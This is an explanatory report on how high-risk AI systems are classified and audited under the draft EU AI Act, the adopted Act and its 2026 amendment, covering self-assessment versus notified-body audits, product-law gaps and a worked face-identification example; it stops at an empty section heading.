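# Audits of high-risk AI systems under the draft EU AI Act, and why learned systems are hard to audit

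## What did the draft AI Act propose, and what is an audit in it?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is a European Union law on the sale and use of AI systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed the first version (the draft) on 21 April 2021 as *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, passed a revised text in 2024 (the adopted Act) and amended it in July 2026 (the 2026 amendment). All three texts centre on high-risk AI systems. Before such a system goes on sale or into use, its maker must show that it meets a set of requirements. This step is legally called conformity assessment, and in some cases an outside organisation has to carry it out.

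The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) argues that the techniques behind AI's economic benefits also create new risks for individuals and society. It cites conclusions from October 2020 that called for action on the opacity, complexity, bias and partial unpredictability of certain AI systems. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the draft, lists aims beyond safety and fundamental rights, including legal certainty for investors, better enforcement of existing law, and a single market for AI. Some member states were already considering their own rules, so companies might have faced different rules in each country.

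The draft sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. Article 5 banned some practices outright, such as social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. High-risk systems formed the next level. A third group had only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's provider had to make sure that people would know they were dealing with a machine. Everything else, from spam filters to video games, had no new obligations, and the European Commission expected most AI to fall into this group. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) counts these as four levels, while the Parliament's summary counts three because it has no separate level for the transparency duties. The adopted Act kept this scheme and banned more practices. The 2026 amendment added a ban on AI systems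 that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

Under Article 6 of the draft, a system could be high-risk in two ways. It could be, or be a safety component of, a product that already needed a third-party check under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Or its use could be listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, exam scoring and the evaluation of evidence by police. Lawyers call the systems listed there stand-alone high-risk systems. The adopted Act kept both routes but exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk.

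Many provisions have different numbers in the draft and the adopted Act. This report gives the draft number first and the adopted number in parentheses, so the article on monitoring after sale is Article 61 (72). Provisions whose number did not change, such as Article 6, are cited with a single number.

### The product-safety model

For AI, the Commission reused the procedure that the EU applies to toys, medical devices and many other goods. Officials call it the New Legislative Framework. Recital 9 of the adopted Act, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), names the framework and the three laws of 2008 and 2019 that make it up.

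Under this model the legislature writes broad requirements, and European standardisation organisations are supposed to supply the detail in technical standards. Article 15, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. A standard that these organisations adopt at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited it, authorities must presume that a system conforming to it meets the matching requirement, as far as the standard covers that requirement (Article 40). A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but must then set out in its written procedures how it will meet the requirement. Where standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can issue "common specifications" with the same legal effect (Article 41). The standards for the AI Act are late, which is one reason for the 2026 amendment.

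Someone then has to check the product against the requirements. If it passes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and by signing takes responsibility for compliance, under Article 48 (47). The provider also puts the CE mark on the product, its packaging or its papers, under Article 49 (48), and may then sell the product anywhere in the EU. The mark is the provider's own statement and does not require a public authority to have approved the product. If an outside assessor examined the product, the assessor's identification number follows the mark. Once a system is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can investigate it and order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it.

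Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview. The software company is the provider, because it developed the system and markets it under its own name. The chain is the deployer ("user" in the draft), because it uses the system in its work. A chain that built such a program for its own hiring would be both provider and deployer.

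Article 3(20) defines conformity assessment as the process of verifying whether a system fulfils the requirements for high-risk AI. The draft offered two main procedures for stand-alone systems. In internal control (Annex VI), the provider verifies its own system without an outside party. In the other procedure (Annex VII), a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system (its written policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its systems) and the technical documentation of the particular system. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated for this work and that must be independent of the provider. The law calls an assessment by such a body "third-party conformity assessment", and "outside audit" is a convenient name for it. For most listed uses, including ranking job applicants, the draft required only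 internal control, and the adopted Act kept that rule.

### What a high-risk system must satisfy

The requirements are the same whoever does the assessing. They fill Articles 9 to 15 of the draft, and the adopted Act kept both the subjects and the numbers:

- Risk management (Article 9): the provider identifies foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduces them, and repeats the exercise throughout the system's life.
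- Data (Article 10): the data for training and testing must be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, a demand that the adopted Act softened to "to the best extent possible" for errors and completeness.
- Documentation (Article 11): before sale, the provider compiles a file on the system that lets authorities and notified bodies judge its compliance, with the contents that Annex IV prescribes.
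- Logging (Article 12): the system automatically records events while it runs.
- Transparency (Article 13): the deployer receives instructions that explain how to interpret the output, how accurate it is, and what its known limits are.
- Human oversight (Article 14): the people in charge can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15): the system performs consistently at a level that suits its purpose, copes with errors, and resists attacks, such as tampering with its training data.

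Some of these requirements concern the finished system, and others concern how it was developed. An assessor can test a stop button directly, but must rely on records or repeat the work to check whether a provider examined its data for bias before training.

### Where the audit is

The word "audit" occurs once in the draft's 85 articles, in Article 70 (78), a confidentiality clause that mentions "inspections, investigations or audits". Point 5.3 of Annex VII is more specific. It requires a notified body to carry out "periodic audits" to make sure that the provider maintains and applies its quality management system, and to give the provider a report. An audit in this strict sense is a follow-up check on a company's procedures, which is much narrower than what most people would understand by an audit of an AI system.

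*Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021), the first detailed treatment of the question, instead defined auditing broadly, as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's present or past behaviour is consistent with relevant principles, regulations or norms. The entity can be a person, part of an organisation or a piece of technology. The paper argued that the draft amounted to a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing, "albeit in other words". The broad definition suits the draft because some of its duties fall on the company, such as keeping a quality management system, and others concern the software, such as withstanding attacks.

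On this definition, conformity assessment is an audit before sale, and post-market monitoring, under Article 61 (72), is an audit afterwards. Monitoring requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. Mökander and colleagues relate both to categories from earlier research. They find that conformity assessment has elements of a functionality audit, which looks at the rationale for using a system, and of a code audit, which looks at its source code. Monitoring adds an impact audit, which investigates the effects of a system's outputs. They think this matters most for systems that continue to learn after sale, since an assessment before sale cannot cover behaviour that the system develops later.

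This reading helps explain why the draft required monitoring as well as a check before a system went on the market. But it uses "audit" so broadly that it is important to specify who is doing the auditing in each case. Under internal control, the provider audits itself, and it runs the post-market monitoring too. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare internal control to what the literature on AI auditing calls internal auditing. They note that an internal auditor can see how developers actually work but is more exposed to collusion, whereas an external auditor has less reason to make the results look good but usually has less access to the company's internal processes. They also list, among the draft's weaknesses, that most high-risk systems would undergo only the provider's own checks.

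### How a learned system is made

The draft defined AI broadly, to include machine learning, statistical methods and expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have written down. The adopted Act's definition is narrower. Its recital 12 distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems" and excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. Machine learning causes auditors the most trouble because the systems it produces, called learned systems, get their behaviour largely from data.

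A programmer could write the rules for ranking job applicants by hand, such as two points for each year of experience and five for a relevant degree. That would be conventional software, and a reader of the code could work out why one applicant ranked above another. To make a learned system, the developer instead collects past applications, say 10,000, with a record of whether a recruiter invited each person to interview. The developer turns each application into a row of numbers, x₁ to xₙ (years of experience, number of previous jobs and so on), and chooses a formula that converts the row into a score. The simplest is score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. The weights w₁ to wₙ are the parameters, and a training procedure sets them instead of a programmer. The procedure starts with arbitrary weights, computes the scores of past applicants, measures how far those scores are from the recorded outcomes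 (1 for an invitation, 0 for none), and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the gap. It repeats this many times, until further adjustments bring little improvement. A neural network works on the same principle, but it passes the numbers through many layers of such sums, with other operations in between, and may have millions or billions of weights.

The developer trains on only some of the 10,000 applications, because a formula with enough parameters can fit the accidents of its examples and then do badly on new applicants, which engineers call overfitting. The developer might train on 8,000 applications and keep 1,000 as validation data, to compare versions of the program and adjust the settings that training does not fit, such as the number of repetitions. The last 1,000 are the testing data, or test set. The developer keeps them out of development so that they can be used for what the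 European Commission calls "an independent evaluation" of the system in Article 3(31) (3(32)), before it goes on sale. If the program agrees with the recruiters in 900 of these cases, the provider can report an accuracy of 90 per cent. This figure measures agreement with past recruiters, so a program that faithfully imitated recruiters who turned good people away for bad reasons would score just as well.

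### The timetable

The draft became law three years after it was proposed. According to European Sources Online, the Parliament endorsed the final text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May; the two institutions signed it on 13 June, and the Official Journal published it on 12 July. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to start in stages. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products.

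The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone both dates. It is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the first of the original deadlines. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market when its date arrives remains exempt unless its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

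## Which AI systems would need an outside audit?

Under the draft, most providers of stand-alone high-risk AI systems would assess their own systems rather than have an independent organisation audit them. Article 43 determines who checks that a high-risk system meets the requirements that come with that label. Of the eight areas of use in Annex III, only biometrics could lead to an outside audit, and a provider could avoid it by following the right standards. The other outside audits would take place where EU product law already requires an outside check of the product that contains the AI.

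### The decision procedure

Articles 6 and 43 together work as a series of questions:

1. Is the AI system a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the laws in Section A of Annex II (Annex I), and does that law require an outside check of the product before sale? If both are true, the system is high-risk. The provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, and the assessment must also cover the AI requirements.
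2. If not, does Annex III list the system's intended use? If it does not, the system is not high-risk and needs no conformity assessment.
3. Does the use fall under point 1 of Annex III, which covers biometrics? If it falls under points 2 to 8 instead, the provider carries out internal control.
4. Has the provider of the biometric system fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications? If so, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. If it has applied them only in part, or if none exist, it must go to a notified body.

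The first question concerns the products listed in Recital 30 of the draft, as published by EU Monitor, which include machinery, toys, lifts, pressure equipment, radio equipment, recreational craft, gas appliances and medical devices. Cars, aircraft and trains have separate approval systems and were outside the procedure. The draft applied only a review clause to them, and the Commission planned to add the AI requirements to the laws covering them at a later date. The adopted Act treats them in much the same way.

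In seven areas, the company that built a system would itself check whether the system complies with the Act, a procedure called internal control. The areas are critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. They cover software that helps officials examine asylum applications, lie detectors for border guards, and systems that decide which emergency call gets an ambulance first.

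Even the biometric exception is weaker than the European Commission described. Under Article 43(1), once complete standards exist, a provider that applies them in full can assess its own face identification system. The Commission's memorandum accompanying the draft said that remote biometric identification systems "would be subject to third party conformity assessment", and recital 64 gives a similar impression, but a recital cannot override an article.

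A company that sells a biometric system to a shopping centre may pick any notified body, but if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for an EU institution, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Article 63(5) of the draft let a member state give this role to its data protection authority or to whichever authority already supervised the police or migration service. Article 74(8) of the adopted Act is stricter and requires a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. The rule only replaces the notified body, so it doesn't affect police systems outside biometrics. For example, a program that evaluates evidence in criminal cases goes through internal control, like other listed uses outside biometrics.

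Under the draft, if a bank provided a credit-scoring system, the financial supervisor would have assessed it as part of its regular review of the bank. The adopted Act dropped this arrangement, so banks now use internal control too.

Article 47 (46) lets a market surveillance authority temporarily allow a particular system onto its national market before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, health or key infrastructure. Under the draft, the authority first had to conclude that the system met the requirements. It also had to inform the Commission and the other member states. If a member state objected within 15 days, or if the Commission thought the authorisation unlawful, the Commission would decide. Medical devices follow the corresponding exception in their own law. The adopted Act also lets police and civil protection authorities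 start using a system in an emergency and request authorisation during or after its use. If the authorisation is refused, they must stop using the system and discard the results.

### Why the Commission limited outside audits

Recital 64 of the draft limits outside audits of stand-alone systems, "at least in an initial phase", because professional certifiers have more experience with product safety and stand-alone systems carry risks of a different nature. For example, a firm that has inspected lifts for decades knows how to judge whether a cable will hold, but may never have judged whether an exam-scoring program treats pupils fairly. Recital 125 of the adopted Act repeats the argument, but first stresses the importance of developing assessment by notified bodies.

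The European Commission added in its memorandum that AI was a very innovative sector and that "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated". Notified bodies would need time to build capacity. In the meantime, the Commission expected strong enforcement after sale to make up for the lack of an outside check beforehand. Providers would have to fully document their compliance and register their stand-alone systems in a public EU database, where authorities and other interested people could look them up.

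The Commission could also cite its 2020 public consultation, in which more than half of the respondents who expressed a view on enforcement favoured combining self-assessment before sale with enforcement afterwards. This is modest evidence that the arrangement would protect the public, since the support came especially from business associations, whose members would be assessing themselves.

Cost was probably a lesser concern. The Commission estimated that verification would cost the supplier of a high-risk system €3,000 to €7,500, on top of €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements. It assumed an average system was worth about €170,000, so verification would cost about 2 to 4 per cent of its value.

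Article 43(6) of the draft let the Commission extend outside audits to any of the other seven areas without a new law, by applying all or part of the notified-body procedure to them. The Commission had to consider how well internal control had worked and whether notified bodies had enough capacity. The adopted Act kept this power and granted it for five years from 1 August 2024, with automatic renewal unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also block an individual extension of outside audits within three months, or six if it asks for more time.

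Article 7 separately lets the Commission add new uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they are at least as risky as the uses already listed. A new use in education or employment would start under internal control, so listing it would not by itself require an outside audit.

### The objections

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for outside assessment to be the general rule for high-risk AI in a joint opinion of June 2021. The Board brings together the national data protection authorities, and the Supervisor oversees the EU institutions. BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, also objected to the draft's reliance on self-assessment. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, complained that the draft left too much to companies that profit from AI.

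The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standardisation bodies with no experience of fundamental rights would write the rules that matter, and that providers would then assess themselves against those rules. On this view, the danger is that a system could go on sale without anyone with expertise in rights being involved at any stage.

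The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, argued in 2021 that the draft's criterion for regulated products did not account for the risks that AI itself adds. Its members sell outside assessments, so it had a commercial interest in requiring them for more systems, but independent researchers have since made the same point.

The Commission argued in its memorandum that auditors were not ready and that enforcement after sale would catch what self-assessment missed. The first argument is stronger than the second, since an outside audit by people who do not know how to examine a hiring program could give false assurance. But a shortage of expertise is a reason to delay outside audits, and auditors mostly gain expertise by auditing, so a regime that sends them almost no stand-alone systems gives them little practice. Enforcement after sale begins when applicants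 may already have missed out on jobs, and they may have no way of knowing that a program was the cause.

### What Parliament and Council changed

Neither the Council of the European Union nor the European Parliament made outside audits the general rule. The Council (2021) rewrote Article 6 to clarify how systems are classified as high-risk and updated the list in Annex III, adding systems that control digital infrastructure or serve as its safety components. Parliament's *Draft Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023) reworded recital 65, which had tied the designation of notified bodies to remote biometric identification. The new wording referred to outside assessments "when so required", which allowed for more of them without adding any.

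The adopted Act widened the biometric category. In the draft, point 1 of Annex III covered only the identification of people at a distance. A system that police used to detect emotions fell under law enforcement, so its provider would have assessed it. The adopted Act puts emotion recognition under biometrics, together with systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics, and both now follow the same rule as face identification. For stand-alone systems, an annex to the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists three specialisms for which a notified body can apply: remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition.

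A second change made the high-risk class smaller by exempting listed systems that pose no significant risk. Under Article 6(3) of the adopted Act, the exemption covers, for example, a system that performs a narrow procedural task or only improves work that a person has already finished. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The provider makes the first judgement on whether the exemption applies, and must document its reasoning and register the system. If the exemption does not apply, the system must meet the high-risk requirements, and in most cases the provider of a stand-alone system checks this itself.

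### The circular test for products

Under the product route, an AI safety component is high-risk only if its product already needs an outside assessment. This route looks stricter than the other because every product it covers is subject, at least in principle, to an outside check, but the presence of AI never creates the need for that check.

Suppose a manufacturer replaces the mechanical cut-off switch in an appliance with a learned system that predicts overheating. If the law covering the appliance lets the manufacturer check the product without an outside auditor, the learned system is not classified as high-risk, even if it makes the appliance harder to predict. The manufacturer then does not need an outside audit and does not have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data, documentation and human oversight.

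The most thorough study of this problem is *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), by four specialists at the German Accreditation Body, the public authority that checks the competence of testing and certification bodies. Its table of the product laws in Annex I, Section A shows which assessment procedures a manufacturer may use for each category of product. Most of these laws build their procedures from eight standard modules, labelled A to H. In module A, the manufacturer assesses the product without an outside body. Module C doesn't require an outside body either, but a manufacturer can use it only together with module B, which does. A product therefore meets the test in Article 6 if the law offers only the combination of B and C, but not if module A is available on its own.

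Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that the link to product law has some logic. If a machine cannot injure anyone, an AI component in it may not need strict treatment. The link also helps spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments, which is an aim of draft recital 63. But legislators mostly wrote the product laws without AI in mind. According to recital 64 of the adopted Act, these laws do not deal with risks specific to AI, yet Article 6 uses them to classify AI systems as high-risk.

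Some product laws partly fix this flaw. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires an outside check for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This requirement also brought those components within the AI Act's high-risk class. Medical device law has similar provisions. Jacobs and colleagues point out that most of the other product laws have none.

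The test can miss plainly dangerous AI systems in custom-made medical devices. Device law sorts products into classes by risk and normally requires a notified body to assess those in the higher classes. It exempts custom-made devices, except implants in the highest class, and relies on other safeguards for the exempt ones. An AI system in an exempt device is therefore not high-risk under the AI Act, even if device law puts the device in a high-risk class. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment where an error could kill the patient. They call the gap a failure of legislative design that needs urgent correction. The gap may be narrow for now, because a device counts as custom-made only if it is made to a written prescription for one particular patient, and most medical software serves many patients. It would matter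 more if personalised medical software became common.

### Products that follow standards

Another gap concerns products that need an outside check unless the manufacturer applies harmonised standards, such as toys and some machines and boats. The test in Article 6 is whether the product "is required" to undergo an outside assessment, and it is unclear whether a product meets that test when the manufacturer can avoid the assessment.

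On a literal reading the answer is no, since the manufacturer always has an alternative to the outside check. An AI safety component in such a product would then never be high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues reject this reading because of Article 43(3), which lets a manufacturer skip the outside check by following product standards only if it also follows standards that cover the AI requirements. Article 43 applies only to high-risk systems, so this rule would have nothing to apply to if such products could never contain one. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that classification should assume the manufacturer has applied no standards. Their table shows that this makes the high-risk class considerably larger.

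The argument is persuasive as legal interpretation because courts avoid readings that make a provision pointless. But it only establishes which requirements apply. A toy maker that followed both sets of standards would have a high-risk system but would not need an outside audit.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

Jacobs and colleagues finished their article before the 2026 amendment was final, so they could comment only on the Commission's proposal for it. The adopted text affects several of the problems they describe, mostly by reducing obligations.

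The new wording clarifies and narrows the term "safety component". The previous definition covered any component that fulfils a safety function, but did not explain what a safety function is. Now a component has one if its intended purpose, which recital 7 leaves the provider to determine, is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. New Article 6(1a) excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, automation, performance or quality control in ways unrelated to safety. Article 6(1b) limits this exclusion: any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies as a safety component. For example, software that plans routes for warehouse robots is meant to save time, which suggests an exemption, but it remains a safety component if a fault could send a robot into a worker. The change will probably matter most for components whose failure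 would cause only inconvenience.

Article 6(1c) narrows the second half of the test. An outside check no longer counts if the law requires it solely for reasons other than health and safety, such as preventing radio interference. A wireless home alarm that uses AI to detect intruders would not be classed as high-risk if preventing interference were the only reason for its outside check.

The European Parliament and Council confirmed that a manufacturer whose product follows standards keeps its choice of assessment procedure even if the product contains a high-risk AI system. If the product's own law does not require an outside assessment, adding the system does not create a duty to get one. Under this wording, a product can contain high-risk AI while its maker still has the option to follow standards, which supports Jacobs and colleagues' view of the classification. But the wording also confirms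 that high-risk status will often not lead to an outside audit.

The same paragraph still requires the manufacturer to have applied standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. Where these do not yet exist, the manufacturer cannot meet the condition and would seem to need an outside body because its product contains AI. The amendment includes no explanation of how to reconcile the two rules in that case.

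The amendment instead moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, alongside the laws on cars and aircraft. The AI Act's requirements and Article 43 therefore no longer apply directly to AI in machines. The Commission must add corresponding health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Three smaller changes also affect the routes. If a system is both part of a regulated product and on the Annex III list, the provider follows the product's procedure. The Commission may waive individual AI requirements for products whose own laws give equivalent protection, and must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The amendment also puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of outside audits for some stand-alone systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. The AI Office must delegate the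 work to notified bodies, so the same systems need an audit but a different body commissions it.

The amendment left the circular test unchanged. AI in a product that needs no outside check still cannot count as high-risk under Article 6(1), so AI in custom-made medical devices is still excluded.

### Four cases

The table shows how the procedure works for four systems. The dates are those on which the amended rules start to apply.

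| System | Under the draft | Under the law as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Program that ranks job applicants | Internal control | Internal control, from 2 December 2027 |
| System that identifies faces in camera footage | Notified body, unless the provider fully applies standards | Same rule, from 2 December 2027 |
| Software that looks for tumours on scans | Notified body under medical device law | Same route, from 2 August 2028 |
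| Learned system that stops a machine when a hand comes near | Depends on machinery law and on the use of standards | Machinery law alone, with an outside check if the system is "self-evolving"; AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |

The applicant-ranking program is the simplest case. It is not part of a regulated product, and Annex III lists recruitment under point 4, so the provider would assess it through internal control, without an outside audit. The provider could not use the new exemption for low-risk systems, because the program profiles people by scoring their likely performance at work. Five years of amendments have not changed which assessment procedure applies.

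The face identification system falls under point 1 if it compares faces with a database of people who may or may not be present. Unlocking a phone does not count because it only checks whether a face matches the owner's. Without complete standards, the provider needs an outside audit. A notified body would audit a system supplied to a private operator, and the market surveillance authority would audit one supplied to the police. If the provider later applied complete standards and chose internal control, neither body would take part, even for a police system. Article 5 separately bans live identification by police in public places, except for purposes such as the search for a missing child.

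The tumour software is a medical device in its own right. Device law generally puts software that supports diagnosis in class IIa or higher, and these classes require a notified body. The software therefore meets both conditions of Article 6(1), and the notified body must check the AI requirements along with the medical ones. The narrower definition of "safety component" makes no difference, because the software is itself the product.

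The law has changed most for machinery. Under the machinery directive in force in 2021, makers of protective devices that detect people could check their own products if they followed harmonised standards throughout. Whether the draft would have treated a learned system in such a device as high-risk therefore depended on the dispute about those standards. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the directive in January 2027, requires an outside check for self-evolving safety components even if the maker follows harmonised standards. It is less clear whether this requirement covers a system that the manufacturer trains in advance and then freezes, since its behaviour no longer evolves once it is in the machine. If the requirement does not cover such a system, the manufacturer may still be able to assess it alone.

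### Which threats each route reaches

The Act requires outside audits mostly for systems that could threaten physical safety. Under the product route, an outside body assesses many medical devices and some other dangerous products. The assessment must include the AI requirements, so it can also address discrimination that harms health. An auditor of skin-cancer software, for example, would have to consider whether the provider's data represented patients with dark skin. Machinery may become an exception, because the amendment requires the Commission to write the new machinery rules as health and safety requirements. If a camera that protects a worker's hands also records the worker's speed, those rules may not cover the recording.

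Some AI systems that could seriously threaten safety need no outside audit. Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These fall under internal control, although their failure could endanger lives "at large scale", according to Recital 34 of the draft. Whether a system needs an outside audit depends on whether product law already provided for an outside assessor, and only loosely on how many people a failure could hurt.

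Among the listed uses that affect privacy, only biometrics can require an outside audit. Even then, the auditor would examine whether the system is accurate, secure and well documented. Data protection law determines whether a shopping centre may scan its visitors' faces, and recital 41 of the draft makes clear that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful. The deployer has to address lawfulness in a separate data protection impact assessment, and Article 29(6) (26(9)) requires it to use the provider's instructions for that assessment.

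For systems elsewhere in Annex III, only the provider checks for threats to privacy and equal treatment before sale. These include systems that monitor employees, score borrowers or assess the risk posed by visa applicants. People who suspect that such a system has wronged them must rely on the courts and on data protection and market surveillance authorities, which normally act only once the system is in use.

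## What would the auditor examine, step by step?

Annex VII sets out the full outside audit. A notified body first examines the company's quality management system and then the AI system's technical documentation. If both pass, it issues a certificate and comes back for periodic audits.

Suppose a company has built a system that compares the faces of visitors to a shopping centre with photographs of 500 people the centre has banned for theft. No complete harmonised standards exist, so the company must go to a notified body. The adopted Act kept this procedure and its annex number. The Act's most important changes concern what the notified body may see.

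### The application

The company applies to a notified body of its choice. It submits the documents describing its quality management system, a list of all the AI systems it develops under those procedures, and the technical documentation for each. It also explains how it will keep the procedures adequate over time. A second application covers the documentation of the face identification system itself. Under Article 55 (62) of the draft, small providers pay lower fees.

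With each application, the company must declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body. This prevents it from applying to several bodies at once and choosing the most favourable answer. It could still try a second body after a refusal, but the refusal would be hard to hide, because Article 46 (45) requires notified bodies to inform one another of the approvals and certificates they have refused.

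### The company's procedures

Article 17 of the European Commission's draft lists thirteen subjects that the company's quality management system must cover. Several concern how the company builds its systems, including how it designs them and controls their quality, what tests it runs before, during and after development, and how it collects, labels and stores data. Others concern what the company does after sale, such as monitoring its systems and reporting serious incidents. The company must also have a procedure for managing modifications and a document that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff.

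The notified body decides whether all this satisfies Article 17. It might ask the face identification company who must approve a software change, which tests must come first, and where staff record the results, though Annex VII does not prescribe these questions. The annex mentions visits to the company's premises only as part of surveillance after approval, so the first approval may rest largely on documents.

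If the procedures fall short, the notified body refuses approval and gives its reasons. The company must correct the procedures before it can complete the assessment, but it does not have to wait for a set period. If the procedures pass, the company must keep applying them and tell the notified body about any planned changes. The notified body then decides whether the approval still holds.

A small company may have simpler procedures than a large one, since Article 17 requires them to be proportionate to its size. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council also let small and medium-sized companies set up their quality management system in a simplified way, which the adopted Act had allowed only for the very smallest. Companies slightly above medium size may also use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. The amended Article 17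 still requires the rigour needed to make the system comply. But a small company's system can scan as many faces as a large company's, so it matters a great deal what the Commission leaves out of the form.

### The system's file

The technical documentation is the main evidence about the system itself. Annex IV of the draft requires at least the following:

- a general description, with the system's purpose, version, hardware and instructions for use;
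- an account of how the company developed it, including any pre-trained components, the main design choices, what the system is designed to optimise, the origin and labelling of the training data, and signed and dated test reports;
- its capabilities and limits, including its accuracy for particular groups of people, the harm it could foreseeably cause, and the measures for human oversight;
- the risk management system;
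- any changes made during the system's life;
- the harmonised standards that the company applied, or a detailed description of its own solutions where it applied none;
- the EU declaration of conformity, which the company can add only once it has passed;
- the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

The adopted Act added two items, an explanation of why the chosen performance measures suit the system and a description of its cybersecurity measures.

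The design choices can be hard to judge. A face identification system typically gives each comparison a similarity score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose 20,000 people visit the shopping centre each day. With a low threshold, the system might wrongly flag 1 visitor in 1,000, or 20 people a day, and miss 5 per cent of the banned people who come in. With a higher threshold, it might wrongly flag only 1 in 10,000, or two people a day, but miss 15 per cent of the banned people. The company has to document which threshold it chose and why. It must also report accuracy for different groups, because an average false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 could conceal a rate of 1 in 250 for, say, older women. Since the company has no complete standard to follow, the notified body must decide whether such figures are acceptable.

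The auditor would look in the file for evidence of two rules specific to remote biometric identification. Article 14(5) of the draft requires the system's design to ensure that nobody acts on a match until at least two people have confirmed it. Article 12(4), numbered 12(3) in the adopted Act, requires the system to log when it was in use, which database it searched, which images produced a match, and who checked the result. The adopted Act kept both rules, but lets EU or national law waive the two-person check for police, migration and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

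The notified body does not always have to examine cybersecurity afresh. Under Article 42, a system with a certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. The 2026 amendment added a similar rule for systems that meet the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products.

### Access and further tests

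Besides the file, the draft gave the notified body full access to the training and testing data, remotely if necessary. It also gave access to the source code if the notified body needed it to judge compliance and gave reasons for its request. The adopted version, published online as the European Commission's *Annex VII*, adds the validation data but limits access to what the notified body needs for its task. It also replaces access to the source code with access to the trained model and its parameters, which the notified body can demand only after it has tried all other reasonable means of checking compliance.

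Article 70 (78) requires a police or immigration authority that developed the system itself to keep the technical documentation on its premises. Only market surveillance authority staff with the right security clearance may read it.

Under point 4.4 of Annex VII, the notified body may ask the company for more evidence or more tests. In the shopping centre example, it might ask for a test with images from ceiling cameras if the company had used only passport photographs. If it isn't satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out adequate tests of its own. Annex VII therefore requires the notified body to read the company's test results, but not to run the system itself if it finds them convincing.

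A company might be tempted to hide bad results. Article 71 (99) of the draft set a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for giving a notified body false or misleading information in reply to a request. The adopted Act lowered these limits to €7.5 million and 1 per cent.

### The decision

If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a technical documentation assessment certificate, which identifies the system, summarises the conclusions and states any conditions. The company can then sign its declaration of conformity and sell the system with the CE mark. If the system fails, the notified body refuses the certificate and must explain why in detail.

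The company can decide how to fix most failures. It can add a missing stop button or rewrite unclear instructions, and then apply again. Annex VII is stricter about training data. If the data do not meet the Act's requirements, the company must retrain the system before applying for a new assessment. The refusal must also explain what was wrong with the data.

Suppose the notified body finds that the company trained its system almost entirely on photographs of young men. The company would have to retrain the system, because collecting better photographs would not change its existing parameters. Retraining would change them, so the earlier test results would no longer describe the system and the company would have to repeat the tests. The retraining rule applies only to training data, so if only the test set were defective, the company would need new tests but the rule would not require retraining.

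The European Commission also proposed heavier fines for non-compliant data than for most other failures. A refused certificate does not in itself lead to a fine. But under the draft, a company that sold a system with non-compliant data risked a fine of up to €30 million or 6 per cent of its turnover, the same as for a banned practice. The limit for breaching the other requirements was €20 million or 4 per cent. The adopted Act set a single limit of €15 million or 3 per cent for breaching either the data requirements or the others.

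### After the certificate

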